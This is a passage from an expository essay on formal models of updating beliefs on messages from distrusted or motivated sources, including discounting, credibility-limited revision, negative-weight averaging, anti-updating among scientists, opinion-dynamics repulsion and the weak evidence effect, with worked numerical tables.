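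Some versions, known as contextual discounting, let the source's reliability depend on which hypothesis is true. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) uses this method to combine different kinds of medical image. In the bridge example, a denial counts against H only to the extent that the source would have been reliable if H were true. If that reliability is 0.4, the probability of H falls to 0.58. No reliability setting can raise it above the prior of 0.7, because the method treats an unreliable source as uninformative, never as one that reverses the truth.

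Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate, the probability to use when there is no evidence. Its usual discounting operation also turns a flat denial trusted to degree 0.1 into 0.1 disbelief and 0.9 uncertainty. A receiver who uses its prior as the base rate and hears nothing else gets 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, the same as linear pooling. If it instead combines the discounted opinion with its prior by Dempster's rule, it gets 0.68 again. The figures differ because Dempster's rule excludes the possibility that a reliable source has denied something true, which lowers the probability that the source is reliable, while linear pooling keeps the source's weight at 0.1.

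All these methods need an estimate of the source's reliability. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* describes how to get one from either a record of the source's past errors or how much it conflicts with other sources. Measuring conflict is easier when there is no record, but it penalises a source that is right when all the others are wrong.

### Ignoring a source below a threshold

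Under credibility-limited revision, a source that isn't credible enough has no influence. The approach comes from a branch of logic that studies belief without degrees, where an agent believes H, believes not-H or suspends judgement. In the standard theory, known as AGM after its founders Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, the agent always accepts new information and gives up whatever conflicts with it. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) adds a set of credible sentences. The agent revises its beliefs as in AGM if the new sentence belongs to the set, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

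This theory assigns credibility to sentences, so a receiver who applies it to distrusted sources has to let the set of credible sentences depend on who is speaking. If the receiver requires credibility of at least 0.5 and the source has 0.1, the receiver's probability for H stays at 0.7 whatever the source says about H.

The rule accepts or rejects each message as a whole. Hansson and colleagues imagine hearing that Australia has a living dinosaur and a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. The tree is plausible, but the agent rejects the combined sentence because of the dinosaur and so learns nothing about the tree. Hansson and colleagues drop one of the AGM principles because it would force the agent to accept both.

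*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle response for sentences of intermediate credibility. The agent stops believing the sentence's negation but doesn't accept the sentence itself. Someone who firmly believed the bridge would reopen would suspend judgement after a half-credible denial. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), which sentences count as credible depends on what the agent currently believes, so a claim the agent rejects today may become credible later.

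A trust threshold lets the receiver skip sources it barely trusts, but it also prevents weak evidence from accumulating. Suppose ten independent sources each deny H, and each deserves trust to degree 0.1. Discounting their reports and combining them with Dempster's rule lowers the receiver's belief in H from 0.7 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the receiver would ignore all ten sources, or even a thousand like them.

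### Changing as little as possible

Dominiak and colleagues propose a rule called inertial updating, which treats a message as a constraint. The receiver adopts the probabilities closest to its prior among those that fit the message. If a fully trusted source says that the chance of H is at most 0.4, the receiver moves from 0.7 to 0.4. If the source says only that H is more likely than not, the receiver stays at 0.7, which already fits.

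The result can depend on how the receiver measures closeness. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) shows that one family of measures gives the same result as conditioning when the message rules possibilities out. If a trusted source rules out this month for the bridge, these measures give next month 2/3 and later 1/3, keeping their old 2:1 ratio. Ordinary geometric distance splits the freed probability equally between them, giving 0.55 and 0.45. When the message is a stated probability, the first family gives the same answer as Jeffrey conditioning.

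When the receiver only partly trusts a source, it averages its prior with the answer it would have reached under full trust. The weight on that answer measures trust and cannot be negative. With a weight of 0.1, a source who says 0.1 moves the receiver from 0.7 to 0.64, as in linear pooling. The rule also handles messages that give no single number to average, such as "at most 0.4", which moves the receiver from 0.7 to 0.67.

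This weighted rule describes behaviour with some success. Dominiak and colleagues report an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) in which people received recommendations from an AI system. Participants tended to keep their beliefs when a recommendation already fitted them and to move towards it when it didn't. The weighted rule accounted for 91% of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. But participants who knew how the system produced its recommendations behaved almost exactly like those who didn't. This weakens the argument that people should use such a rule because they lack a model of the source, since having one apparently made no difference.

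### What the zero floor costs

With the receiver at 0.7, and with a flat denial counted as a probability of 0 where a rule needs a number, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Source says 0.1, credibility 0.1 | Flat denial, credibility 0.1 | Either message, credibility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.63 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Discounting with Dempster's rule | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
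| Subjective logic, prior as base rate | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Credibility-limited revision | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted inertial updating | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The main objection is that none of these rules can raise the receiver's credence above 0.7 in the last column, even when the source is as anti-reliable as the angler. Conditioning gave a credence of 0.95 after a denial from a source that was an informed liar with probability 0.9. A receiver with a zero floor treats that source as uninformative and so ignores the information in its denial. A receiver who gives the angler a small positive weight does even worse, because it moves slightly towards the empty bank.

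Positive weights can also mislead when the source is only biased. Suppose a contractor nearly always says there is a 95% chance of finishing on time, and this month says 75%. Averaging raises the receiver's probability from 0.7 to 0.705, although anyone who knows the contractor would take 75% as bad news. The receiver could correct the 75% for the contractor's bias before averaging, but that requires a model of the source, which this view was meant to avoid.

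Defenders of the floor can reply that wrongly inverting a source produces a large error. Suppose a source is either reliable (right 80% of the time) or anti-reliable (wrong 80% of the time), whether or not H is true. After a denial, a receiver who started at 0.7 should move to 0.37 if the source is reliable and 0.90 if it is anti-reliable. Measured as squared distance from the correct figure, the error from staying at 0.7 is 0.11 if the source is reliable and 0.04 if it is anti-reliable. The error from moving to 0.90 is zero if the source is anti-reliable but 0.29 if it is reliable. Moving to 0.90 therefore has a lower average error than staying at 0.7 only if the receiver was more than 72% sure, before the denial, that the source was anti-reliable.

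A short record rarely justifies that much confidence. Someone who guesses on eight yes-or-no questions will get two or fewer right about one time in seven. If one source in twenty is wrong 80% of the time and the rest are guessing, more than three-quarters of the sources with a record this poor are guessers. Experience with forecasts also favours simple rules. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling frequently outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit, that is, to fit chance patterns in past data.

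This is a good argument against completely reversing a source on thin evidence, but the receiver can also make a smaller revision. In the same example, a receiver who conditions on the message moves above 0.7 as soon as it thinks the source is more likely to be anti-reliable than reliable, and only slightly at first. By its own probabilities, it never expects to do worse than it would by staying at 0.7. The case for a floor at zero therefore depends on receivers being poor judges of which sources reverse the truth. That is plausible for strangers and for political opponents, whom people may be too ready to see as liars, but much less so for an angler with an obvious motive.

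## Third view: give a distrusted source a negative weight

The third view allows the source's weight to be negative. When the receiver's self-weight ε is above 1, the source's weight, 1 − ε, falls below zero, and the receiver moves away from the source's opinion. For example, a receiver at 0.7 who hears 0.1 and uses an ε of 1.2 moves to 1.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

But plain averaging soon gives values outside the range from 0 to 1. With ε at 1.6, the same calculation gives H a probability of 1.06 and not-H a probability of −0.06. Some supporters of negative weights drop the minus sign, some keep it and try to interpret it, and others stop the receiver's update before any probability leaves the range.

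### How Allahverdyan and Galstyan build their rule

Allahverdyan and Galstyan drop the minus sign. Their rule covers any list of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. The receiver gives possibility k a probability of p_k, and the source gives it q_k. They start with sources that deserve some trust and require the rule to meet these conditions:

- The receiver scores each possibility using only the two probabilities for it, then rescales the scores to add up to 1.
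- A possibility that the receiver puts at zero stays at zero, since the receiver presumably had logical or factual grounds for excluding it.
- If the two opinions have no overlap, so that each gives zero to everything the other thinks possible, the receiver does not change its mind.
- If the two opinions are identical, the receiver does not change its mind either.
- It makes no difference whether both sides state their probabilities as fractions or as percentages.

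The conditions on distant and identical opinions come from experiments in which such messages hardly persuaded anyone.

The receiver then revises its opinion in two steps. It first averages the two opinions, giving each possibility the value εp_k + (1 − ε)q_k. Averaging alone would break the condition about zeros, because a receiver who had excluded H would start to believe it slightly whenever a source gave it some probability. The receiver therefore projects the average back onto its old opinion by logarithmic pooling, raising the old opinion to the power μ and the average to the power 1 − μ.

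Allahverdyan and Galstyan reach this form by requiring that further evidence have the same effect whether the receiver takes it into account before or after projecting. The number μ measures how firmly the receiver holds on to its old opinion. At 1 it never changes its mind, and near 0 it accepts the average almost as it stands. They set μ to 1/2, which turns the powers into a square root:

new p_k ∝ √( p_k × [εp_k + (1 − ε)q_k] )

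The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the receiver calculates the right-hand side for every possibility and divides each result by the total. With ε at 0.9, the receiver in the bridge example ends at 0.67. Linear pooling gave 0.64, so the projection moves the receiver about halfway back to 0.7.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan compare the projection with "trimming", the human habit of ignoring the parts of someone's advice that are too far from a reference point. They admit they have no strong reason for averaging first, but find that the reverse order gives similar results.

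### Self-weights above 1

When ε is between 0 and 1, the receiver moves towards the source. If neither side has excluded any possibility, a receiver who hears the same opinion often enough ends up sharing it. When ε is 1, the source has no effect. Other things besides low credibility can raise ε. Allahverdyan and Galstyan mention that people discount opinions simply because they are someone else's, and that people know the reasons for their own views but not for the source's.

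They then imagine a source with such low credibility that ε exceeds 1. The average can now be negative for a possibility that the source thinks much more probable than the receiver does, and a negative number has no real square root. They therefore use the size of the average and ignore its sign:

new p_k ∝ √( p_k × |εp_k + (1 − ε)q_k| )

A signed measure adds up like a probability but can take negative values. Allahverdyan and Galstyan try to derive the absolute values by assuming that the receiver's beliefs also depend on hidden factors, such as emotional states. They call this derivation preliminary and leave the meaning of the signed measure as an open problem.

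The next table applies Allahverdyan and Galstyan's formula to the bridge example, where a receiver at 0.7 hears 0.1. They did not calculate these figures themselves.

| Self-weight ε | Source's weight | Average for H | Average for not-H | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
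| 2 | −1 | 1.30 | −0.30 | 0.76 |
| 2.75 | −1.75 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.90 | −0.90 | 0.69 |
| Very large | Very negative | – | – | Approaches 0.60 |

Up to 1.5, the results are what a supporter of negative weights would want: more distrust moves the receiver further away from the source. At 1.5, the average for not-H is zero, so a message from a source the receiver doesn't believe makes it certain of H. This certainty is permanent, because a possibility at zero stays at zero whatever any other source says later.

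The result is also very sensitive to the exact message. With ε still at 1.5, a message of 0.15 or 0.05 moves the receiver's belief to about 0.91, while a flat denial moves it only to 0.88.

When ε exceeds 1.5, the average for not-H is negative. Dropping the sign turns it back into support for not-H, and this support grows as ε rises. At 2.75 the receiver is back at 0.7, and at higher values it moves towards the source's opinion. For very large ε, only the size of the gap between the two opinions matters. On a yes-or-no question, this gap is the same for H and not-H, so the source's figure no longer affects the result. The receiver's confidence in H approaches 0.60, which is below its original 0.7, whatever the source says, be it 0.1 or 0.9.

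With more possibilities, the reversal comes sooner. Suppose a rival thinks the fish are equally likely to be in any of ten pools, and the angler names one. If the angler always lies and picks one of the nine empty pools at random, conditioning rules out the named pool and raises the probability of each of the others from 1/10 to 1/9. The rule gives the same answer when ε is about 1.11. But at 1.25 the named pool's probability is back to 0.1, and at 2 it is 0.18, so the rival would think that pool twice as likely as any other.

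### Split beliefs and repeated messages

Allahverdyan and Galstyan are mainly interested in quantities that can take many values, such as an amount of rain or a date. They represent each opinion as a curve that peaks at the most probable value. When the receiver's and source's curves are close together and about equally wide, the receiver's peak moves away from the source's by (ε − 1)/2 of the gap between the peaks. If ε is 1.2, it moves away by a tenth of the gap.

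One of the cases they plot can be restated in dates. Suppose the receiver's belief about when the bridge will reopen is a bell curve centred on day 20 with a standard deviation of 10 days. The source's belief has the same shape but is centred on day 30, and ε is 2. The receiver's peak moves to about day 18 and becomes taller. The curve falls to zero near day 32, then rises to a second, smaller peak near day 36. About a tenth of the receiver's probability now lies beyond day 32.

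Allahverdyan and Galstyan treat the two peaks as a form of cognitive dissonance, the psychological term for holding conflicting beliefs. A more favourable reading is that a receiver who thinks a source is lying about a date has some reason to doubt that date, but the true one could be earlier or later. The receiver has a single opposite answer to move towards only when the question is yes-or-no.

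This kind of movement away depends on the source's credibility. When the opinions are so far apart that the receiver's and source's curves barely overlap, the receiver hardly changes its mind, even with ε above 1. Allahverdyan and Galstyan note that experiments did not support the opposite idea, suggested by early psychologists, that people move away from messages far from their own view.

If the source keeps repeating the same opinion and ε stays at 2, the smaller peak moves towards the source's date, while the larger one narrows and moves further away. Allahverdyan and Galstyan find that the curve stops changing after about a thousand rounds. They take the smaller peak to mean that there is some chance the receiver will eventually be persuaded, and they compare this with an experiment in which people who at first resisted a series of messages later gave way. In the model, though, the receiver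 puts only part of its probability on the source's view and keeps the rest far from it.

On the bridge question, when ε is 1.2 and the source keeps reporting 0.1, the receiver's confidence in H rises from 0.7 to 0.77, 0.84 and then 0.96 over the first three reports. The fourth report lowers it to 0.94, although nothing about the source or the bridge has changed. With further reports, the receiver's confidence settles at 0.92.

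### What it would take to make the rule a norm

Allahverdyan and Galstyan offer their rule as a description of people with confirmation bias, the tendency to handle new information in ways that favour what one already believes. They call the Bayesian approach the normative standard, though they doubt that it suits persuasion. The rule's strange results at high ε may not count against it as a description, since real people might never distrust anyone that much, but a norm has to give sensible results in those cases too.

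It would also need a way to choose ε, which Allahverdyan and Galstyan leave as a free parameter. Values of ε above 1 cannot be probabilities.

One option is to choose the ε that gives the same answer as conditioning. Take the source from the first view that is an informed truth-teller with probability 0.1, an informed liar with probability 0.3 and a coin-flipper otherwise. Its flat denial raised the receiver's probability for H from 0.7 to 0.78. Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule gives exactly this answer when ε is 1.2. But that value works only for this receiver and this message:

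| Prior for H | Message | Conditioning | The rule with ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Denial | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | Assertion | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | Denial | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | Denial | 0.88 | 1 |

The source is the same in every row. To choose an ε that gives the right answer each time, the receiver would first have to compute the posterior from the likelihoods, and it would then no longer need ε.

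A receiver could avoid the worst results by keeping ε low enough that every average stays positive. In the bridge example, the limit is 1.5 if the source says 0.1 and about 1.43 if it flatly denies H. The receiver would therefore have to hear the message before knowing how much distrust it could safely express.

Another problem remains even when the negative weight is small. The rule compares the message with the receiver's own opinion, so the same message can push two people in opposite directions. Suppose a source says 0.6 and two listeners both use an ε of 1.2. The one who began at 0.7 rises to 0.71, and the one who began at 0.5 falls to 0.49. Under the first view, two listeners who conditioned on the same likelihoods would move in the same direction.

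A negative weight is therefore easiest to defend as a rough shortcut. If a receiver has good reason to think that a source reverses the truth, a self-weight slightly above 1 will usually move the receiver's opinion in the right direction on a yes-or-no question, provided that opinion and the source's message are on opposite sides of the source's neutral point. The reason for thinking that the source reverses the truth still has to come from the likelihoods.

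### Negative values for hidden possibilities

In *Extended probabilities and their application to statistical inference*, the statisticians Michele Caprio and Sayan Mukherjee keep the negative weight and interpret it. They suggest that a receiver may distrust a source because it suspects the source is hiding something. For example, a house buyer may know about the damp and the old wiring but suspect that the seller knows of other problems.

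An extended probability is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive if the receiver already knows about the possibility and negative if the possibility is still hidden. The absolute values for the individual possibilities add up to 1.

Caprio and Mukherjee explain the negative sign through betting. In a common interpretation, a person's probability for an event is the price they consider fair for a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens. The receiver cannot bet on a possibility it has not yet discovered, so it imagines a double who shares its opinions but can place the bet. If the double would pay 20 cents, the receiver records −0.2, which becomes 0.2 when the receiver discovers the possibility. Caprio and Mukherjee see this as an advantage because the receiver does not have to think up new probabilities each time it discovers a possibility. They also argue that nobody can exploit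 the negative values in a bet, since the receiver cannot bet on undiscovered possibilities.

They apply this to the boomerang effect by changing Allahverdyan and Galstyan's averaging step. The self-weight now varies across possibilities and over time. It is above 1 for a hidden possibility and drops below 1 once the receiver discovers it. The source regains credibility as the receiver learns that the possibilities it suspected are real, until the receiver has only ordinary probabilities and positive weights.

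A single hidden possibility is enough to test whether this produces movement away. Suppose the receiver's double would give it a probability of 0.2 and the source gives it 0.5. The receiver records −0.2. With ε at 1.2, the average is

1.2 × (−0.2) + (1 − 1.2) × 0.5 = −0.24 − 0.10 = −0.34

In Caprio and Mukherjee's interpretation, the receiver has moved closer to the source, even though −0.34 is further from 0.5 than −0.2 on the number line. The minus sign means only that the receiver cannot bet yet, and the size of the number is how probable the possibility is. The size has risen from 0.2 to 0.34, which is closer to the source's 0.5. The double would now pay 34 cents for a bet that was worth 20 cents before the source spoke.

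The minus sign on the prior causes this. If the receiver had started from an ordinary prior of 0.2, the same weights would have given 0.14, a clear move away from the source's opinion. With a negative prior, the prior and the source's opinion both push the value further below zero, so its size grows whatever that opinion is. If the source had given the possibility only 0.05, the size would have grown to 0.25, away from the source. The size therefore moves away from the source's opinion only when the source thinks the hidden possibility less likely than the receiver does.

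The increase does not last either. When the receiver discovers the possibility, Caprio and Mukherjee have it flip the sign of its own earlier value, −0.2, rather than that of the −0.34 that the source influenced. The receiver then averages again with a self-weight below 1. A self-weight of 0.9 gives 0.23, a small step from 0.2 towards the source.

Their model highlights a real reason for distrust that the other rules leave out, the suspicion that something is missing. But a receiver can also represent this suspicion with ordinary probabilities, by giving "something I haven't thought of" a positive probability and dividing it up when more details emerge. This takes more work than using extended probabilities, but it is always clear whether a belief has grown stronger or weaker.

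### Distrust that grows with disagreement

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall use a rule that can count a source's evidence against the claim it supports without producing impossible probabilities. Their example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two camps of doctors distrust each other's evidence although both want to help patients.

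In their model, a group of scientists chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour B test it and share their results honestly with everybody. Scientists treat their own results as certain but doubt those of colleagues whose beliefs differ from theirs, and they use Jeffrey conditioning to allow for the doubt.

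Suppose Jill, a scientist, thinks treatment B has a 0.1 probability of being better, and her colleague Ian thinks the probability is 0.9. Ian tries B on one patient and reports a success. Suppose also that B works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. If Jill were sure the report was true, her probability would rise to 0.14. If she were sure the treatment had failed, it would fall to 0.07.

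How much Jill believes Ian's report depends on the distance between their beliefs, here 0.8, times a multiplier that sets how quickly her mistrust grows with that distance. When the product is 0, she accepts the report completely. When it is 1, she thinks a success is exactly as likely as she did before Ian's report, so she learns nothing. When it is above 1, she thinks a success is less likely because Ian reported one, which O'Connor and Weatherall call "anti-updating". If the multiplier is 2, the product is 1.6, and Jill's probability that B is better falls from 0.10 to 0.074.

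This rule turns out to be a form of averaging. Jill's new belief is a weighted mean of her old belief and the one she would have if she trusted Ian fully, and her self-weight ε is the distance times the multiplier:

1.6 × 0.10 + (1 − 1.6) × 0.143 = 0.074

O'Connor and Weatherall also stop Jill's probability that the patient recovered from falling below zero. At zero, she treats Ian's report as proof that the patient did not recover, and her belief that B is better falls to its minimum of 0.07. More distrust cannot lower that belief further or move it back towards Ian's.

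The rule is also easier to compare with conditioning. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that one can work backwards from it to find the likelihoods a Bayesian would need to reach the same answer. In this example, Jill would have to think Ian is about nine times as likely to report a success after a failure as after a success. That might be a fair view of a paid propagandist, but it would be extraordinary to believe it of a colleague just because he disagrees about a treatment.

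O'Connor and Weatherall think the rule is understandable, though they don't claim it is rational for an individual. Jill's own beliefs are her best guide to whether Ian has been getting things right. If an uncle holds strange beliefs about quartz and auras, it's reasonable to take his documents about a political murder plot less seriously. This example supports giving the uncle less weight, but not treating his documents as evidence that no plot exists.

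O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model with groups of 2 to 20 scientists, a range of success rates for B and 1,000 trials for each combination of settings. They compared anti-updating with a version in which scientists ignore colleagues whose views are too far from their own. Without mistrust, every group eventually agreed, usually on the better treatment. When scientists could ignore one another, half of all trials ended in lasting disagreement, although O'Connor and Weatherall warn that this share depends on the settings they chose.

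Anti-updating made lasting disagreement slightly more common and generally left more scientists favouring the worse treatment. Sceptics who ignored distant colleagues settled at various low probabilities that B was better, but for those who anti-updated, that probability kept falling until they were more than 99% sure that B was worse. Some of them had begun with moderate doubts, and good evidence from like-minded colleagues might have persuaded them if they had not also been reacting against the enthusiasts.

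These results count against using disagreement as a sign that a source reverses the truth, at least among honest people. They are weaker evidence about dishonest sources, because the model has none. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a group set up by cigarette companies in 1954 that spread misleading results about smoking. Scientists had good reason to discount its reports. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a safer test is whether a source's results keep differing from those of most other sources.

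Disagreement also has a weakness as a measure of reliability, because scientists are always at distance zero from themselves. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) observes that everyone in the model therefore treats their own evidence as certain. Someone who is badly wrong will distrust the people who could correct the mistake and will never have a reason to distrust themselves.

### Repulsion in models of opinion

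Negative weights are also common in opinion dynamics, a field that simulates how views spread through a population. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues review this work in *Opinion dynamics* (2025) and call the mechanism distancing or repulsion. A standard model by Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard has two thresholds. When two people meet, their opinions move closer together if they differ by less than the smaller threshold, and further apart if they differ by more than the larger one. Between the two thresholds, their opinions don't change.

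Repulsion in this model is averaging with a self-weight above 1. If two people at 0.7 and 0.1 each move away from the other by a fifth of the gap, the first moves to 0.82, the same value that plain averaging gave with ε at 1.2. The second moves to −0.02, which is below the bottom of the scale. Starnini and colleagues report that modellers usually prevent this by resetting such opinions to the end of the scale or by shrinking changes near the ends. These fixes keep the simulation running, but nobody derives them from what a reasonable person would believe.

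Repulsion can make people more moderate. Starnini and colleagues point out that this happens when someone with mildly negative views is repelled by a much more negative message. In most simulations, however, repulsion divides the population. Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe (2020), in *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models*, prove that when everyone either attracts or repels everyone else, with no neutral zone in between, the population must end in either total agreement or two opposed camps at the extremes. Kann and Feng (2023), in *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities*, present a model inspired by partisan politics and found that opinion splits into more groups when people are repelled by those they disagree with than when they ignore them. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) describes a related model in which a single "entrenchment"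 setting produces both a bias towards one's own view and the backfire effect.

In most of these models, opinions are neither true nor false, so the models cannot show whether a receiver should move away from a distrusted source. They could still support the third view as a description of how people behave if only negative weights could explain why real populations divide.

Weights that never fall below zero can also divide a population. In *The Role of Mistrust in the Modelling of Opinion Adoption* (2021), agents estimate the same quantity and use Bayes' rule to judge how likely each message is to be false. The further a message lies from an agent's own estimate, relative to both sides' uncertainty, the more likely the agent thinks it is false and the less the agent moves. Its weight on a distant source shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. In simulations with 10,000 agents who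 initially gave each message a 70% chance of being sound, the population still split into separate clusters unless the agents were unsure enough at the start. Polarisation is therefore weak evidence that people give their opponents negative weights, since it also appears when they give them almost no weight.

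## Fourth view: ask why the sender chose this message

A campaigner wants people to believe that the bridge will stay closed. If an engineer had written a report predicting a delay, the campaigner would publish it. Suppose such a report has an 80% chance of existing if the bridge will stay closed this month, and no chance if it will reopen. The campaigner publishes no report and says only that building projects often run late.

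The remark is true, and it would count slightly against H if a disinterested speaker made it, but here it raises the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.92. In 100 situations like this one, the bridge would reopen in 70, and in all of those the campaigner would have no report and would make the remark. In the other 30, the campaigner would publish a report in 24 and make the remark in six. H is therefore true in 70 of the 76 situations in which the receiver hears the remark.

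On the fourth view, the receiver should work out what a persuader must have known, or lacked, to choose its message. The first view takes a source's habits as given, for example by assigning a fixed probability that the source is an informed liar. The fourth view derives those habits from what the source wants, what it knows and what else it could have said. The receiver still conditions on the message. In the campaigner's case, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the bridge will stay closed is 0.2, so the receiver has good reason to lower its credence in that claim even though the campaigner tells no lies.

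### Correcting for a known bias

In the simplest version, a single number stands for the sender's aims. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for opinion dynamics models*, consider beliefs about a quantity, such as a price. The receiver thinks that the source's figure x equals the true value plus a constant bias Δ plus random noise. If the receiver's prior and the noise both follow bell curves, the receiver subtracts the bias and moves part of the way towards what remains:

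change in belief = ω(x − Δ − θ0)

Here θ0 is the receiver's prior estimate. The fraction ω is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances, so it is small when the source is noisy or the receiver was already fairly sure.

Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth exactly its asking price, so θ0 is 0. The seller's agent says it is worth £3,000 more. The buyer expects agents to overstate values by £5,000, and so treats this as an honest estimate of £2,000 below the asking price. If the two variances are equal, ω is 1/2, and the buyer's estimate changes by ½ × (3 − 5 − 0) = −1, in thousands of pounds. The agent's favourable message therefore lowers the buyer's estimate by £1,000.

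The next table applies the formula to other messages, with all figures in thousands of pounds relative to the asking price.

| Agent's figure | Change with Δ = 5, equal variances | Change with Δ = 5, noise variance four times the prior's | Change with Δ = 8, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4.0 | −1.6 | −5.5 |
| 0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

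More noise makes every change smaller, while a larger bias makes the movement away stronger and extends it to more messages. The buyer moves away from the agent's figure only when it lies between θ0 and θ0 + Δ, where the agent has praised the house less than the buyer expected. Outside that range the buyer moves toward the figure, up if it is above the range and down if it is below. The downward move is quite large, because an agent who admits that a house is overpriced is speaking against the seller's interest. Chen and Zaman suggest that correcting for bias in this way could explain why partisans in a Twitter experiment moved away from opposing views.

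A second buyer who began at −4 would move up to −3 after hearing the agent's 3. So the same message moves the two buyers in opposite directions, as it can under a negative weight. But here both buyers move towards the corrected figure of −2, and the gap between them halves.

With bell-curve noise, the agent's claim that the house was worth £100,000 more than the asking price would raise the buyer's estimate by an implausible £47,500. Enormous errors almost never happen under a bell curve, so the buyer has to treat an enormous figure as evidence about the house. Chen and Zaman replace the bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make wild errors uncommon but quite possible. When an unbiased source sends a message far from the prior, the receiver's belief then changes by roughly twice the prior variance divided by the distance between the message and the prior. With a prior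 variance of 1, a message of 10 moves the receiver by about 0.2 and a message of 100 by about 0.02, compared with 5 and 50 under bell-curve noise of the same variance as the prior.

A Bayesian with this model of the source therefore almost ignores extreme messages, such as a claim that the Earth is flat. As messages become more extreme, the change in its beliefs shrinks towards zero. Its beliefs can move away from the message only if it suspects that the source is biased.

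Even a suspected bias doesn't always have that effect. Chen and Zaman also consider a source that sometimes reports the truth with noise and sometimes recites a fixed figure whatever the truth is, like a spokesperson with a party line. Suppose the two are equally likely, the fixed figure is around 5, and all the variances are 1. A message of 3 then raises the receiver's estimate by about 0.5, whereas the same message lowered it by 1 when the source had a constant bias of 5. A message of 5 has almost no effect, since it is almost certainly the fixed figure. A receiver who knows only that the source leans towards 5 therefore also needs to know whether it inflates the truth or sometimes ignores it.

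### Weak arguments from motivated speakers

The campaigner's remark is an example of the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence for a conclusion makes people believe it less. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) gives the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. A juror may reason that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it.

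Their model starts with an imaginary naive listener who takes every piece of evidence at face value. The speaker chooses among true pieces of evidence, and is more likely to choose one the more it would persuade the naive listener. When every available piece of evidence is equally informative, the rule is:

chance of choosing a piece of evidence ∝ (naive listener's probability for the speaker's goal after seeing it)^β

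The exponent β measures how keen the speaker is to persuade. When β is zero, the speaker picks at random, and when it is very high, they always pick the strongest piece of evidence. The real listener knows how the speaker chooses and uses the probability of each choice as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks is above five inches. Each stick is between one and nine inches long. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides the average is above five inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. The judge knows this, and neither contestant can fake a stick.

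To calculate the effect of a contestant's motive, suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches long from one to nine. Before anyone shows a stick, the probability that the average exceeds five inches is 0.47 (the average can also be exactly five). The contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" then shows a stick.

| Stick shown | Probability of "longer" if the contestant picks at random | Probability of "longer" if the contestant always shows the longest |
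|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A six-inch stick is above average, so at face value it favours "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, the other four would have to be nearly as long for the average to exceed five inches, which is very unlikely. The judge can reach this conclusion without suspecting dishonesty.

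In the experiment, 723 people first imagined themselves as the contestants. They saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge, saw one stick, and gave their opinion on a slider with 50 as the neutral point. About two-thirds (485 people) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a stick only an inch from the midpoint, their average rating for the contestant's side was 34.7, well below neutral. The other 238 had expected something weaker, and their average was 50.1.

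The theory predicts this difference, since weak evidence should count against the speaker only if the listener expected the speaker to give their best evidence. But the experiment doesn't establish that the expectations caused the judgements, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups. Those who expected weaker sticks may have been less attentive, although the researchers used attention checks and asked for explanations. Everyone also played contestant before judge, which may have made them think about motives.

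A simpler model, from Craig McKenzie and colleagues, did nearly as well. It assumes that listeners have a minimum acceptable strength for an argument and count anything weaker as evidence for the other side. On a measure of fit that penalises flexible models, where lower is better, the best version of the motivated-speaker model scored −16.4 and the minimum-strength model −13.3, each with a standard error of about 9. The main evidence for the motivated-speaker model is that this minimum depends on what a person expects of the speaker, and the minimum-strength model does not explain why it should.

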